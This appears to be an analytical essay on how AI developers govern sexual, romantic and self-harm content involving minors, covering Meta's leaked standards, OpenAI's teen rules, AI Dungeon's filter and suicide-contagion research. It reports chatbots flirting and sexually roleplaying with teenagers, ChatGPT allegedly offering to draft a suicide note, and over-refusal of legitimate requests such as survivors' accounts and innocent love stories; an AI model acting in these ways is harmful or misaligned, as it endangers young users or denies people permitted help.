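Is sexual writing about minors bad in itself if no child was involved in making it? The philosopher Morgan Luck described a similar problem with video games in *The Gamer's Dilemma* (2009). Millions of people commit murders in video games, and most players defend this by saying that nobody dies. But nobody would be hurt in a game about sexually abusing a computer-generated child either, and almost everyone finds that game intolerable. Either the two differ in a morally relevant way, or people should change their minds about one of them.

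Luck considered several possible differences between virtual killing and virtual child abuse and found none of them sufficient. Virtual abuse might be more likely to lead to the real act, but that claim needs evidence. Players might kill in order to win but abuse a virtual child for its own sake, yet a designer could write a game in which abusing the child was the way to win, and this wouldn't make it acceptable. Children deserve special protection, but this doesn't explain why that protection should extend to children who don't exist, or why killing a virtual child should seem less bad than molesting one.

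Christopher Bartel (2012) replied that a game of this kind would contain child pornography, which is wrong even when no real child appears in it. He drew on Neil Levy's argument that such pornography presents inequality as erotic, and so harms women as well as children by feeding a view of sex as domination. Luck and Nathan Ellerby (2013) answered that a game could leave the act off screen and so contain nothing pornographic, but that many people would still object to a player choosing the act.

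OpenAI's rule fits Bartel's position rather well, since it bans the sexualised portrayal but allows a story in which the abuse happens off the page. Luck and Ellerby's objection is more relevant to roleplay, where the user takes a part and makes choices. If a user plays an abuser in a scene that always fades to black, the model might never write a graphic line. Developers can treat this as participation, and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit what the company calls underaged sexual roleplay.

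Stephanie Patridge (2011) offered another answer, that some images have a social meaning that players can't choose to ignore. Someone who laughs at a racist caricature can't excuse the laughter by pointing out that the picture shows no real person, because the caricature's meaning comes from how people have treated one another. On this view, the meaning of a sexualised picture of a child is similarly tied to the actual abuse of children. The argument extends easily enough to text, but it needs an explanation of why violent imagery doesn't also have such a meaning, given how many people are murdered.

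Rami Ali (2015) argues that comparing virtual murder with virtual abuse is unfair, because people usually imagine the murder as part of a story and the abuse as something done for its own sake. Ali thinks both can be acceptable as part of a serious story, and both are objectionable when a player does them purely to enjoy simulating them. This reply is the least helpful to a developer that wants a flat ban, because it implies that a good novel could justify an explicit scene.

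The best reason for thinking sexual writing about minors wrong in itself seems to be that it is written to produce real arousal, with a child as its object, even though the events are invented. Most violent writing is different, because the fear or excitement readers feel at a fictional murder is rarely a wish to kill. This reason applies with some force to a company whose product would write the material to order. It doesn't apply to scenes written to horrify, so to justify refusing those as well, developers have to argue that they are difficult to tell apart from scenes written to arouse.

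### What the ban costs survivors and novelists

Some of the books that have taught readers the most about child sexual abuse describe it directly. Maya Angelou's memoir *I Know Why the Caged Bird Sings* (1969) tells how her mother's boyfriend raped her when she was eight. In Toni Morrison's *The Bluest Eye* (1970), a father rapes his daughter, and Morrison tells the scene largely from his point of view so that readers can't dismiss him as an inexplicable monster. Kate Elizabeth Russell's *My Dark Vanessa* (2020), like OpenAI's example, concerns a teacher and a fifteen-year-old pupil. It includes sexual scenes because the narrator has spent years calling the abuse a love affair.

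The usual reply is that writers can still depict abuse non-graphically, and for most purposes it is a good reply. They can convey dread, confusion and the long aftermath without sexual detail, which many survivors would rather not write anyway. The ban also doesn't stop anyone from writing a book. Angelou, Morrison and Russell wrote theirs without a chatbot, and a novelist today can draft the prohibited scene alone and use a chatbot for everything else.

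The reply is weaker for people who need help with text they have already written. OpenAI's exception for text that users paste in doesn't cover this material. A survivor who has written a graphic account in Portuguese can't have the model translate it into English for a lawyer, and one who spells poorly can't have the spelling corrected. The usual argument for the exception, that the user already has the text, would apply to both of them. But it would also apply to an offender who wants to translate and improve a collection of stories, which is presumably why OpenAI rejects the argument for this material.

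The required factual tone can also be a problem. It suits a crisis conversation, but a memoirist may want to write in anger, or in the baffled voice of the child she was. A model that has learned to treat the subject as dangerous may also refuse a survivor's non-graphic account. This over-refusal may come just after the survivor has told the story for the first time.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google jointly commissioned guidance from the Tech Coalition, an industry group, on how AI systems should respond when someone discloses child sexual exploitation or abuse, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). For professionals, OpenAI checks who they are before they start. It plans to give child-safety police units a tool that reviews long chat logs and builds timelines, with access dependent on the agency's authorisation. A developer could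 in principle do something similar to help translators of legal testimony or organisations that work with survivors, without relying on the model to assess a stranger's story from within a conversation.

### AI Dungeon's filter

The first large attempt to enforce such a rule in interactive fiction went badly. *AI Dungeon*, a text adventure made by the Utah start-up Latitude, let players type any action and had a language model continue the story. By 2021 it was using OpenAI's GPT-3. That spring, as Tom Simonite reported in *Wired*, OpenAI found that some players were generating stories about sexual encounters with children, and asked Latitude to stop them.

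Latitude introduced a filter in April 2021, and players soon found it blocking innocent stories. In one well-known example, it flagged the phrase "8-year-old laptop". The filter seems to have been reacting to a number and a few suspicious words rather than to what the sentence meant. Players were even angrier to learn that Latitude's staff might read private stories that the filter had flagged. Many of them had written about sex between adults, or about their own lives, assuming nobody would see it.

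Later that year, Latitude said it would stop reviewing unpublished single-player stories and suspending people for them, and would instead prevent the model from generating the forbidden material. This protects players' privacy, but the company learns less about anyone who keeps trying to generate it.

Today's models would understand the laptop. The choice about privacy is still with developers, and OpenAI has chosen to look.

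### How OpenAI detects and reports attempts made through stories

OpenAI reported in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) that some users asked outright for abusive images, while others asked for stories that placed minors in sexual or abusive situations. Some uploaded abuse images, either to request detailed descriptions of them or as part of a fictional sexual roleplay. When users upload such images during roleplay, the fiction accompanies a real crime against a real child, which is a reason for companies not to treat stories as a separate and harmless category.

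OpenAI compares each uploaded file's digital fingerprint, or hash, with those of known abuse images, and uses a classifier from the child-protection organisation Thorn to find uncatalogued ones. Neither method works on newly written stories. For text, the company checks the user's prompt, runs classifiers that take context into account, and monitors for patterns of abuse. Trained staff read a conversation only after a classifier has flagged it. This is narrower than unrestricted reading, but it is the same basic arrangement that upset *AI Dungeon*'s players.

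OpenAI says it bans accounts that try to obtain such stories, and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for these reports, "when apparent CSAM is involved". Elsewhere in the same article it promises to report every attempt to generate or upload CSAM or other exploitation material, which could be read to include text. The narrower statement is closer to US federal law, which requires online companies to report apparent child pornography but defines it as visual, so a story by itself generally creates no duty to report. The most likely reading is that OpenAI bans users who only ask for a story, and also reports those who upload an abuse image.

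Apps built on OpenAI's models are subject to the same rules. When an app's user tries to generate or upload such material, OpenAI notifies the developer and gives them a chance to ban the user. If the problem persists, OpenAI bans the developer.

OpenAI says it sent NCMEC 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the first half of 2024. In between, ChatGPT gained many users, and OpenAI added ways to upload images and expanded its reviewing, so the figures don't show that abuse grew eightyfold. They also don't show how many reports involved a story.

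Outsiders can't easily check how well the safeguards work. OpenAI points out that US law makes it illegal to test a model with CSAM, even simulated CSAM, and has asked governments for legal protection for responsible safety work. The federal definition of CSAM covers visual material, so this obstacle should be smaller for written stories, but a tester who collected text the model should have refused to write could still end up with legally obscene material.

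In November 2026, OpenAI added a more gradual response. When someone tries to find abusive material, ChatGPT now interrupts with a warning that explains the consequences and directs them to help. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also removes the flagged conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, though specialist support stays available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. OpenAI has also joined Lantern, a Tech Coalition programme through which companies share warning signs, so that someone banned from one service is easier to spot on another.

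The warning is a sensible addition, because a ban doesn't help people who are frightened by their own interests and may send them elsewhere. There is some evidence for this approach. Joel Scanlan of the University of Tasmania, one of the researchers OpenAI consulted, had earlier led an evaluation of a warning and help chatbot that appeared when people searched for abuse material on the British version of Pornhub. Such searches fell during the trial, and in about four out of five sessions where the warning appeared, the person didn't search for abuse material again. But someone coaxing a chatbot through a long story has put in more effort than someone typing search terms into a pornography site, and may be harder to deter.

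The other main November release, a free classifier for vetted organisations, detects abusive images. In OpenAI's test on user uploads, it flagged 48% fewer images than the existing tool while catching about as many abusive ones, so the share of flagged images that were really abusive roughly doubled. SafetyKit, a company that tried it early, found that it detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. OpenAI has published no comparable figure for written stories, where a classifier has to infer a character's age and the scene's purpose from the prose.

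## When does romantic roleplay with a young user cross the line?

The ban on sexual writing about minors doesn't settle what a chatbot should do when a fifteen-year-old wants it to be her boyfriend. It could call her beautiful, say it missed her and promise that nobody else will ever understand her, without writing anything sexual. In early August 2025, Meta's internal rules still let its chatbots have romantic conversations with children. A year later, OpenAI was telling its models not to use romantic language with teenagers.

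### Meta's leaked standards

Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz revealed Meta's rules on 14 August 2025, after reviewing an internal document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Meta's staff and contractors used it to decide which replies to treat as acceptable when building and training the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document.

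Under these standards, a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". It could not, however, "describe sexual actions to a child when roleplaying", according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed 'Romantic or Sensual' Chats With Children* describes one approved sample reply, a scene of physical intimacy that ended short of a sexual act.

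Meta drew a similar line for comments on a child's appearance. A chatbot could describe a child "in terms that evidence their attractiveness", and Meta approved a reply that admired the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The chatbot could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. That age is odd because Facebook and Instagram don't accept users under 13, so Meta's clearest limit left out the teenagers who were allowed to have accounts.

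Meta noted in the document that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". But if reviewers have to accept a romantic reply to a child, their scores will do little to discourage the model from writing more.

Both limits depended on how explicit the words were, which is a reasonable basis for a film's age rating because the audience only watches. But a child in a romantic conversation with a chatbot is taking part in a courtship with it, however mild the chatbot's language.

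### Meta's explanation

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic roleplay with children. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Horwitz that the passages "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta should never have allowed such conversations. The company declined to share the updated document.

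The passages were probably not just mistakes. Senior people often approve long documents without reading every line, so a stray example could survive in a document of more than 200 pages. But somebody wrote examples on either side of each limit and chose an age for one of those limits, which looks like a considered decision, even if few people took part in it. Stone may still be right that the passages contradicted Meta's wider policies. If so, the people training the chatbots were working from the wrong rules.

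Stone said those wider policies prohibit content that sexualises children and "sexualized role play between adults and minors". Read literally, the policies as he described them would still permit a chatbot to play a girl's boyfriend if it avoided sexual language, because a chatbot isn't an adult and telling a girl that it thinks about her all day isn't clearly sexualised.

He acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. The *Wall Street Journal* had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted and engaged in sexual roleplay with teenagers, and *Fast Company* had reported that some of its sexually suggestive chatbots resembled children. Senator Edward Markey had also warned Mark Zuckerberg about the company's chatbots in a September 2023 letter, which Markey's office cited when it wrote to Meta after the Reuters report.

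Meta may also have had trouble learning about the problem from the children themselves. In *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids*, Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who has testified to Congress about teenagers' safety on Instagram, asked which category a teenager should choose when reporting a chatbot that had "sexually spooked" them, since forms designed for complaints about people don't fit very well. He wants Meta to count bad experiences with chatbots even when the child doesn't block or report anything, perhaps by adding a button beside the existing one for a bad response. Meta would then have an early sign that a chatbot was flirting with children, whatever its written policy said.

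### The revised guidelines

In late August 2025, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid potentially inappropriate romantic conversations with teenagers. It also temporarily limited teenagers to a smaller set of AI characters, which are chatbots with a name and personality that Meta or its users created.

That autumn, Business Insider obtained the guidelines that Meta's contractors were now using. According to Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*, they bar content that "enables, encourages, or endorses" child sexual abuse. They also bar romantic roleplay if the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play one, and advice to minors about potentially romantic or intimate physical contact. Chatbots may still discuss subjects such as abuse but not take part in conversations that could enable or encourage it.

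The first of these rules follows the usual test closely. A chatbot may answer a girl who asks whether what her uncle does to her is abuse, or a student who asks how groomers win a child's trust. It may not help the uncle or tell him that he is doing nothing wrong.

The roleplay rule is the more important change, because it no longer matters how explicit the conversation is. Contractors have to consider who the user is and what part the chatbot is playing, so a chatbot that plays a young user's boyfriend fails even if the conversation is chaste. The rule also covers chatbots that play minors, so an adult can't have a romance with a fifteen-year-old character.

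The rule on advice about potentially romantic physical contact is harder to defend. It covers a fourteen-year-old who asks whether to hold somebody's hand at the cinema, and also one who asks how to tell her boyfriend that she doesn't want to be kissed. The second girl is trying to set a limit, and a chatbot that declines to answer gives her less help than a magazine advice page would. Meta presumably wanted to stop its chatbots from coaching children towards sex, but a ban on encouragement would be enough to do that.

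### OpenAI's romance clauses

OpenAI tightened its rules in stages. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) listed "reducing" sexual, romantic or violent roleplay among the protections for users the company identified as under 18. OpenAI didn't explain how much romantic roleplay would still be allowed.

OpenAI's Under-18 principles of December 2025 were firmer, ruling out immersive romantic roleplay, first-person intimacy, and sexual or violent roleplay with teenagers, even in non-graphic scenes. *OpenAI tightens AI rules for teens but concerns remain* (Knutsson, 2025) confirms that the ban applies even if the user calls the request fictional or educational. According to the technology site CW Pakistan, this means ChatGPT may not act as a teenager's boyfriend or girlfriend, or describe physical closeness with them.

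The words "immersive" and "first-person" limit what the clauses cover. In an immersive roleplay, the user is inside the scene and the chatbot answers in character. A third-person story about two people falling in love is neither. The clauses still apply when a chatbot plays the user's boyfriend in a fictional scene, but they don't seem to prohibit fiction about romance.

The violence clause could cover more than OpenAI intended. If a fourteen-year-old plays a knight in an ordinary fantasy adventure and the chatbot plays the goblin he is fighting, that is first-person violent roleplay, which the clause covers even when it isn't graphic. A model that applied the rule sensibly would probably allow the goblin fight and refuse to roleplay a realistic school stabbing, but it would be relying more on the rule's purpose than on its wording.

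OpenAI went further in August 2026, when it launched a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026), the company now also wants ChatGPT to avoid romantic language with teenagers, avoid making them emotionally dependent on it, and never suggest that it is conscious or has feelings. O'Leary (2026) adds in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* that the principles prohibit ChatGPT from claiming to be human or sentient.

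These additions apply outside roleplay. Suppose ChatGPT helps a girl with her algebra every evening, and one night it signs off by saying it missed her yesterday and hopes she won't stay away so long again. The December 2025 roleplay clauses wouldn't apply, because it isn't playing a character or saying anything romantic. But the August 2026 principles forbid the message because it implies a feeling and invites dependence.

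Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, said her team chose what to restrict in ChatGPT for teenagers by listing hypothetical cues that "might make a teenager kind of develop a relationship to it" (Ortutay, 2026, *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*). A claim to have feelings is a plausible cue, and few teenagers lose anything valuable if ChatGPT stops making it. But the list reflects what experts expect to cause attachment, and research on actual teenagers could show that some cues matter much more than others.

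A chatbot's warmth may cross the line with a young user. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points out that teenagers can set the chatbot to be friendlier, warmer and more enthusiastic, while OpenAI's principles forbid romantic language and emotional dependence. The two don't strictly conflict, since a good teacher can be warm without being romantic. But a lonely teenager may grow attached to a chatbot that always responds warmly, even if it never claims to have feelings. OpenAI says its customisation options make the chatbot feel personal while keeping it clearly a tool and not a friend. That claim would be more convincing if the company published data on how attachment varies with the warmth setting.

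O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, argues that information from earlier conversations helps ChatGPT apply safeguards consistently and recognise worrying patterns. This argument is sound, because a romance that builds up over weeks may look innocent in any one message. But a chatbot also needs memory to be a convincing boyfriend, since a young user would soon lose interest in one that kept forgetting their name. Memory helps only if OpenAI also trains the model to recognise a developing attachment and respond to it.

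Apps that use OpenAI's technology can have the same problem. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced ready-made policies for classifiers, the separate models that label messages. One of these policies covers romantic or violent roleplay. The children's technology organisation everyone.ai, which advised on the work, later wrote its own policy on exclusivity and overreliance. This extra policy was probably worth having, because a classifier for romantic scenes could miss a chatbot that discourages a teenager from seeing friends.

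### Character.AI and Meta withdraw their characters

Character.AI and Meta eventually withdrew some chatbot features from teenagers altogether. Character.AI ran an app where people talked with user-made characters, such as historical figures, anime heroes and imaginary boyfriends. In October 2025, when it was already facing lawsuits from families, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower that limit.

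Character.AI let teenagers keep using its characters in other ways, such as making videos. It also introduced Stories, in which the user picks characters and a genre and makes choices as the plot unfolds. Teenagers could still direct a romance between two characters, but they could no longer chat freely with a character at any hour and have it answer as a friend or lover.

Meta first planned to leave the decision to parents. In October 2025 it announced controls that would let them switch off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters or block particular characters. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters across its apps until a new version was ready, though they could still use the Meta AI assistant.

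OpenAI lets teenagers type whatever they like and relies on its model to decline romance, so the model has to recognise romance in many different forms. Character.AI avoided that problem by removing the chat box for teenagers, but this also ended harmless conversations, such as those with a fictional chemistry tutor. Meta's suspension of its characters had the same drawback, and teenagers kept an assistant that could also turn affectionate if Meta trained it badly.

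All three companies also need to know which users are teenagers. OpenAI has said that it will give users the under-18 version when it isn't confident of their age, so some adults will lose access to romantic roleplay until they prove their age. That seems reasonable, because an adult can correct the mistake, while a thirteen-year-old wrongly treated as an adult has little reason to report it.

### The user, the character and the chatbot's role

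Most cases depend on the user's age, the age of the character in the romance, and whether the chatbot narrates the romance or plays the partner. The grid below applies OpenAI's rules and Meta's revised guidelines. Neither company has published a rule for every box, so "probably" marks an inference from their wording.

| User | Love interest | Chatbot narrates | Chatbot plays the love interest |
|---|---|---|---|
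| Adult | Adult | Both companies allow a love story, and their rules for adults decide how explicit it may be | Both probably allow it, though OpenAI's models must not undermine the user's human relationships |
| Adult | Under 18 | Both probably allow a non-sexual love story, and neither allows a sexual one | Meta forbids it, and OpenAI forbids any sexual version |
| 13 to 17 | Adult | Both probably allow a non-graphic story about adults in love | Both forbid it |
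| 13 to 17 | Under 18 | Both probably allow a non-sexual story of first love | Both forbid it |

The character's age makes no difference when a chatbot plays a teenager's partner, because the age is only a detail someone typed in, and a company's product still produces everything the character says. Most parents would much rather see their daughter with a boy of sixteen than a man of thirty, but a chatbot playing a sixteen-year-old is not her peer. A real boy of that age is as inexperienced as she is, has moods and obligations of his own, and may break up with her.

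Barring romantic roleplay with minors, whatever the character's age, also removes a reason for adults to lie. If a chatbot could play a sixteen-year-old user's sixteen-year-old boyfriend, an adult who wanted a romance with a child character would only have to claim to be sixteen. Teenagers can still get around the rules by claiming to be adults, which is why companies try to estimate users' ages instead of simply asking.

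The narration column needs judgement as well. Suppose a fifteen-year-old asks for a story in which a pupil and her teacher fall in love and everybody comes to see that they were right. The chatbot could write it in the third person, without a kiss, and stay within the grid. But the story would present a grown man's pursuit of a pupil as admirable, and the reader is the pupil's age. This is closer to encouragement than to depiction, and it could do real harm to a reader whose own teacher is pursuing them. OpenAI's sample answer to a similar request offers a story about the consequences of the relationship, and that would suit this reader too.

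### A sixteen-year-old who wants a love story

A sixteen-year-old might ask ChatGPT for a story about first love. In the story, two boys paint the scenery for a school play and argue about the colour of a castle. On the last night, one of them kisses the other behind the set.

ChatGPT should write the love story, including the kiss. The boys are minors, so the story can't contain sexual detail, but a kiss isn't sexual detail. ChatGPT narrates the story rather than playing a character who speaks to the user. OpenAI says it wants its teenage protections to preserve the ability to "learn, create, and explore", and it has committed to treating teenagers as neither children nor adults. Sixteen-year-olds fall in love, and refusing to write about it would be condescending.

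The August 2026 ban on romantic language could make it hard for ChatGPT to write a love story. A model that applied the ban to every word it wrote would have to refuse, or write the boys as friends instead. But according to Mishkin, the company was looking for cues that lead a teenager to form a relationship with the chatbot, and one schoolboy in a story telling another that he loves him isn't such a cue. The ban therefore most likely concerns how ChatGPT addresses the user, though OpenAI could remove the doubt by adding an example that says so.

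If the user wants one of the boys to tell the story in the first person, the answer shouldn't change. "First-person intimacy" is a problem when the chatbot is the "I" and the user is the other person. A narrator remembering a kiss behind a castle is talking to readers in general, as narrators in novels do.

Shared writing is harder to judge. If the user writes one boy's lines and the chatbot writes the other's, they may be producing a script together, and a teenager who asks whether a line sounds natural is clearly working as an author. After an hour, though, the user may have stopped making suggestions and started answering as himself. Often the chatbot's character begins to ask about the user's real day, or the user tells the character things that have no place in the plot, and neither is working toward an ending any more. By then the chatbot is playing his romantic partner, and it should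 step out of character.

It would be silly for a chatbot to refuse to read Juliet's lines with a girl who is learning Romeo's for a school production. Yet the rule, taken literally, forbids it. The reading is first-person romantic roleplay with a teenager, the chatbot plays a thirteen-year-old, and the rule makes no exception for educational purposes. But because the script is fixed, the chatbot can't adapt Juliet's lines to what it learns about the girl or change where the scene goes. This is hardly "immersive" in the sense that worries OpenAI, and a model should be able to recognise the difference.

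### The same user wants a boyfriend

Suppose the same sixteen-year-old, instead of asking for a story, writes that he has never had a boyfriend and would like ChatGPT to be one. He wants it to be called Daniel, be sixteen, and say good night to him. He adds that he doesn't want anything sexual.

ChatGPT should decline despite the user's last remark. That remark might have made the roleplay acceptable under Meta's old standards, which prohibited little except sexual description. The roleplay is still a problem under OpenAI's principles and Meta's revised guidelines because Daniel would be his romantic partner.

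When the user has just confided in the chatbot, a bare refusal could sound like a judgement on his loneliness or on his being gay. Judging by OpenAI's commitments, a better reply would say plainly that ChatGPT is an AI and can't be his boyfriend, take his wish for one seriously, and ask whether there is anybody he can talk to about it. It might also offer to write the story about the two scene painters. ChatGPT shouldn't say that it wishes it could be Daniel, because that would imply a feeling and sustain the idea of a relationship.

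He may then ask to practise telling a boy in his class that he likes him, with ChatGPT playing the boy. A strict model would decline again because the roleplay is first-person and concerns romance. But the exercise is meant to help him speak to a real person, which is what OpenAI wants for him. One cautious solution is for ChatGPT to help him decide what to say and describe several ways the boy might respond, including a kind refusal, without playing the boy. This gives him most of the practice without a chatbot telling him it likes him back.

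### What teenagers lose

Opponents of a ban can fairly say that romance is an ordinary part of growing up and that teenagers have always explored it through fiction. Teenagers read Judy Blume's *Forever* (1975) and Alice Oseman's *Heartstopper* comics, write fan fiction, and have acted out love stories with one another online since long before chatbots. Playing a part lets a shy person try out feelings with little risk. For a gay teenager in a hostile town, a chatbot may be the only available partner that won't tell anyone.

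A ban on romantic roleplay could also send some teenagers somewhere worse. If ChatGPT refuses, they may turn to a companion app with fewer rules, or to a stranger on a roleplay forum who is older than he claims.

Most of the first argument supports fiction that the rules still allow. Blume and Oseman narrated their love stories, and a chatbot can narrate one for a sixteen-year-old. The ban stops the chatbot from playing the teenager's partner, who, unlike a boy in a novel, can answer at three in the morning. A chatbot partner also never wants anything for itself and never minds being interrupted, so a teenager gets little practice in noticing what another person wants.

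Companies also have a commercial reason to make a chatbot partner hard to leave. Knutsson reports that advocates worry about chatbots encouraging long, possibly addictive sessions, and think that refusing some requests could help break that pattern. The worry is stronger for romantic roleplay, where saying good night can feel like abandoning someone.

The claim about displacement is more serious, though nobody knows how often displacement happens. The risk is a good reason to apply similar rules across the industry and to refuse kindly enough that the teenager keeps talking. It does less to justify a large company providing the romance, since the same argument would justify selling teenagers almost anything they could buy elsewhere.

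O'Leary writes that nearly nine in ten of the teenagers who use ChatGPT turn to it in a given week for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. OpenAI could use this figure to argue that few teenagers will miss what it has removed, but some of the same teenagers may also want romance, and the figure doesn't show how many. It would also be a poor guide to demand on an app such as Character.AI, which people opened to talk to characters.

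There is little direct evidence on whether romantic roleplay harms teenagers, and there probably never will be much, because no ethics board would let researchers assign fifteen-year-olds to a year of it with a chatbot. Given that uncertainty, banning chatbots from playing a teenager's partner seems the better risk. If the ban is a mistake, teenagers lose one kind of game but keep the love stories, whereas mistakenly allowing the roleplay would mean that some of them spend a formative year attached to a product. A company can also relax a ban later more easily than it can end relationships users have already formed.

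The same reasoning doesn't justify refusing the story about the two scene painters, because it gives the user no partner to become attached to. But a model whose training has made it cautious whenever a teenager mentions love may refuse it anyway. OpenAI warns developers that unclear definitions can lead to "overly broad filtering". It names sexual content, self-harm and violence among the areas for its new under-18 evaluations, but not romance. It would be useful to add innocent requests for love stories, with equal numbers about a boy and a girl, two girls, and two boys, to see how many the model refuses and whether it treats the three groups alike.

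## How may a chatbot write about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders?

A teenager who can't get a love story from ChatGPT can find one in a library, but someone who tries to talk to a chatbot about suicide may have told nobody else, so a refusal could do serious harm. Developers therefore have to decide how a chatbot should talk about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, as well as what it must withhold.

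### What the developers allow

Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, the model should help a distressed person feel heard and explore what they are going through, instead of trying to fix the problem. It shouldn't offer a diagnosis, recommend medication or claim to know how the person feels, and it "should never change or quit the conversation". In one example, a user says they have let everyone down again and might kill themselves. OpenAI rejects a reply that says the model isn't a therapist and gives a helpline number, one about the many great things in life, and one that changes the subject. The approved reply acknowledges how painful it is to feel you have let people down, suggests confiding in a friend, relative or counsellor, and then gives crisis numbers.

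Users and app builders can adjust this guidance with an explicit request, such as one for a brisker tone. They can't override the root rule against encouraging or enabling self-harm, which also requires the model to urge anyone in imminent danger to get help immediately.

Anthropic similarly wants its chatbot, Claude, to respond with compassion and point people towards helplines, professionals, friends or family. Automated systems in its consumer app look for moments when this information might help. These include requests for advice on helping someone else and, Anthropic says, some fiction, so a novelist may see support information beside a scene about suicide.

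The published rules also allow facts and recovery stories. An adult can ask how clinicians treat anorexia or request a story about a man who stops hurting himself. Google's guidelines for its Gemini app restrict instructions rather than the subject itself. Meta's Community Standards for posts let people describe their own recovery from self-harm or an eating disorder.

Fiction about suicide itself is more contentious. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the model should not give suicide instructions "by default", but should help an adult who wants a story that depicts a suicide. The story must still leave out any usable method, because OpenAI's root rule against enabling self-harm applies.

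A *Los Angeles Times* opinion article republished by ArcaMax disputes that fiction is a good reason for ChatGPT to discuss suicide at all. It cites a lawsuit in which a couple allege that ChatGPT offered to help their son write a suicide note. The example is a good one because a character's suicide note is one of the few parts of such a story that a reader could use unchanged. A chatbot can usually show a sister reading the note without quoting it. But the danger of writing these notes doesn't justify refusing to help with every novel in which somebody dies.

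### What they forbid

All four companies prohibit help with methods. Under Google's guidelines, Gemini should not produce instructions for suicide or other self-harm, including eating disorders. An archived version of Anthropic's usage policy also groups eating disorders with self-harm, and adds "unhealthy or compulsive exercise".

A chatbot can do harm by approving of a user's plan for self-harm, even if it never mentions a method. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) therefore gives separate scores for conversations about self-harm intent and for requests for instructions. OpenAI's usage policies also prohibit promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to its October 2025 safety summary. Anthropic's archived policy extended this prohibition to unattainable standards of beauty, and gave criticism of somebody's body shape as an example. The policy therefore barred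 users from uploading a photograph of themselves and asking what was wrong with their figure.

It makes sense to single out concealment, as Anthropic's policy does, because families and friends can't help with something they don't know about, and secrecy is often part of the illness. But a woman whose self-harm ended ten years ago might ask what to wear to a summer job interview so that nobody notices her scars. A literal reading of "conceal" could stop Claude from answering. A sensible model would help her, because she wants privacy and doesn't plan to hurt herself again.

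The ban on romanticised portrayal is the least clearly defined of these prohibitions. Meta's Community Standards ban content that celebrates self-harm, even in fiction, but the words "celebrate" and "promote" give little guidance on whether a model may write a sad story with a beautiful funeral. Suicide researchers have studied romanticised portrayal more closely than the developers have.

### Where the rules differ for teenagers

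OpenAI's short comparison, *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, tells the company's models to balance safety, helpfulness and autonomy for adults. For teenagers it adds protection against "exposure to or promotion of harmful topics". The word "exposure" makes a large difference because an honest, bleak story about self-harm exposes its reader to the subject without promoting it.

It is unclear how far OpenAI takes this. In September 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers "even in a creative writing setting". OpenAI's December 2025 principles were milder. They called for "extra care" with the subject, which implies that the model will sometimes discuss it. In August 2026, the headline of Ortutay's article on ChatGPT for Teens described a chatbot that doesn't talk about suicide.

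If a fifteen-year-old had to write an essay on whether Ophelia drowns herself in *Hamlet*, Altman's wording would require ChatGPT to refuse to help. Under the December principles it should help, and perhaps check whether the pupil starts writing about herself. The December approach is better because schools will keep teaching *Hamlet*, and a refusal would mainly teach pupils that they can't talk about suicide.

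The rules on secrecy are firmer for teenagers. Besides refusing to help them conceal harm, ChatGPT must put safety ahead of autonomy when the two conflict, according to CDO Magazine. Altman said that OpenAI would try to contact a suicidal teenager's parents or, if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities. With ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI added parental notifications about eating disorders, though Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports that testers received none on newly linked accounts.

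Meta set a stricter limit in August 2025, when it said it would train its chatbots to avoid conversations with minors that describe self-harm, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. A Meta spokeswoman told TechCrunch that the chatbots would not engage with teenagers on self-harm, suicide or disordered eating, and would instead direct them to expert resources. Anthropic requires users of Claude to be 18 or over, so it has less need for a separate version for teenagers.

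### Imitation and coping

All these rules are based on the idea that what people read or watch can affect whether they harm themselves. The sociologist David Phillips (1974) tested this idea with suicides reported on the front page of the *New York Times* between 1947 and 1968. He compared the number of American suicides after each story with the number in the same month of neighbouring years, and found a rise after 26 of 33 stories. Phillips called this the Werther effect, after the hero of Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), which some cities banned because officials thought young men were copying his suicide.

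Thomas Niederkrotenthaler of the Medical University of Vienna and colleagues (2020) pooled the better later studies. Suicides rose by about 13% after news coverage of a celebrity's suicide (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%). When the coverage named the method, deaths by that method rose by 30% (18% to 44%). General reporting about suicide made no detectable difference.

These studies count deaths across whole populations, so they can't show that the people who died had seen the coverage. But a bad winter or a recession should raise deaths by every method, not mainly the one in the newspapers. This is the best evidence for withholding methods. General reporting showed no effect, which suggests that mentioning suicide is not dangerous in itself.

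Fiction can have a similar effect. Keith Hawton and colleagues (1999) collected records from 49 British emergency departments before and after an episode of the hospital drama *Casualty* in which a character deliberately harmed himself. The number of patients who had harmed themselves in the same way was 17% higher in the first week after the broadcast and 9% higher in the second.

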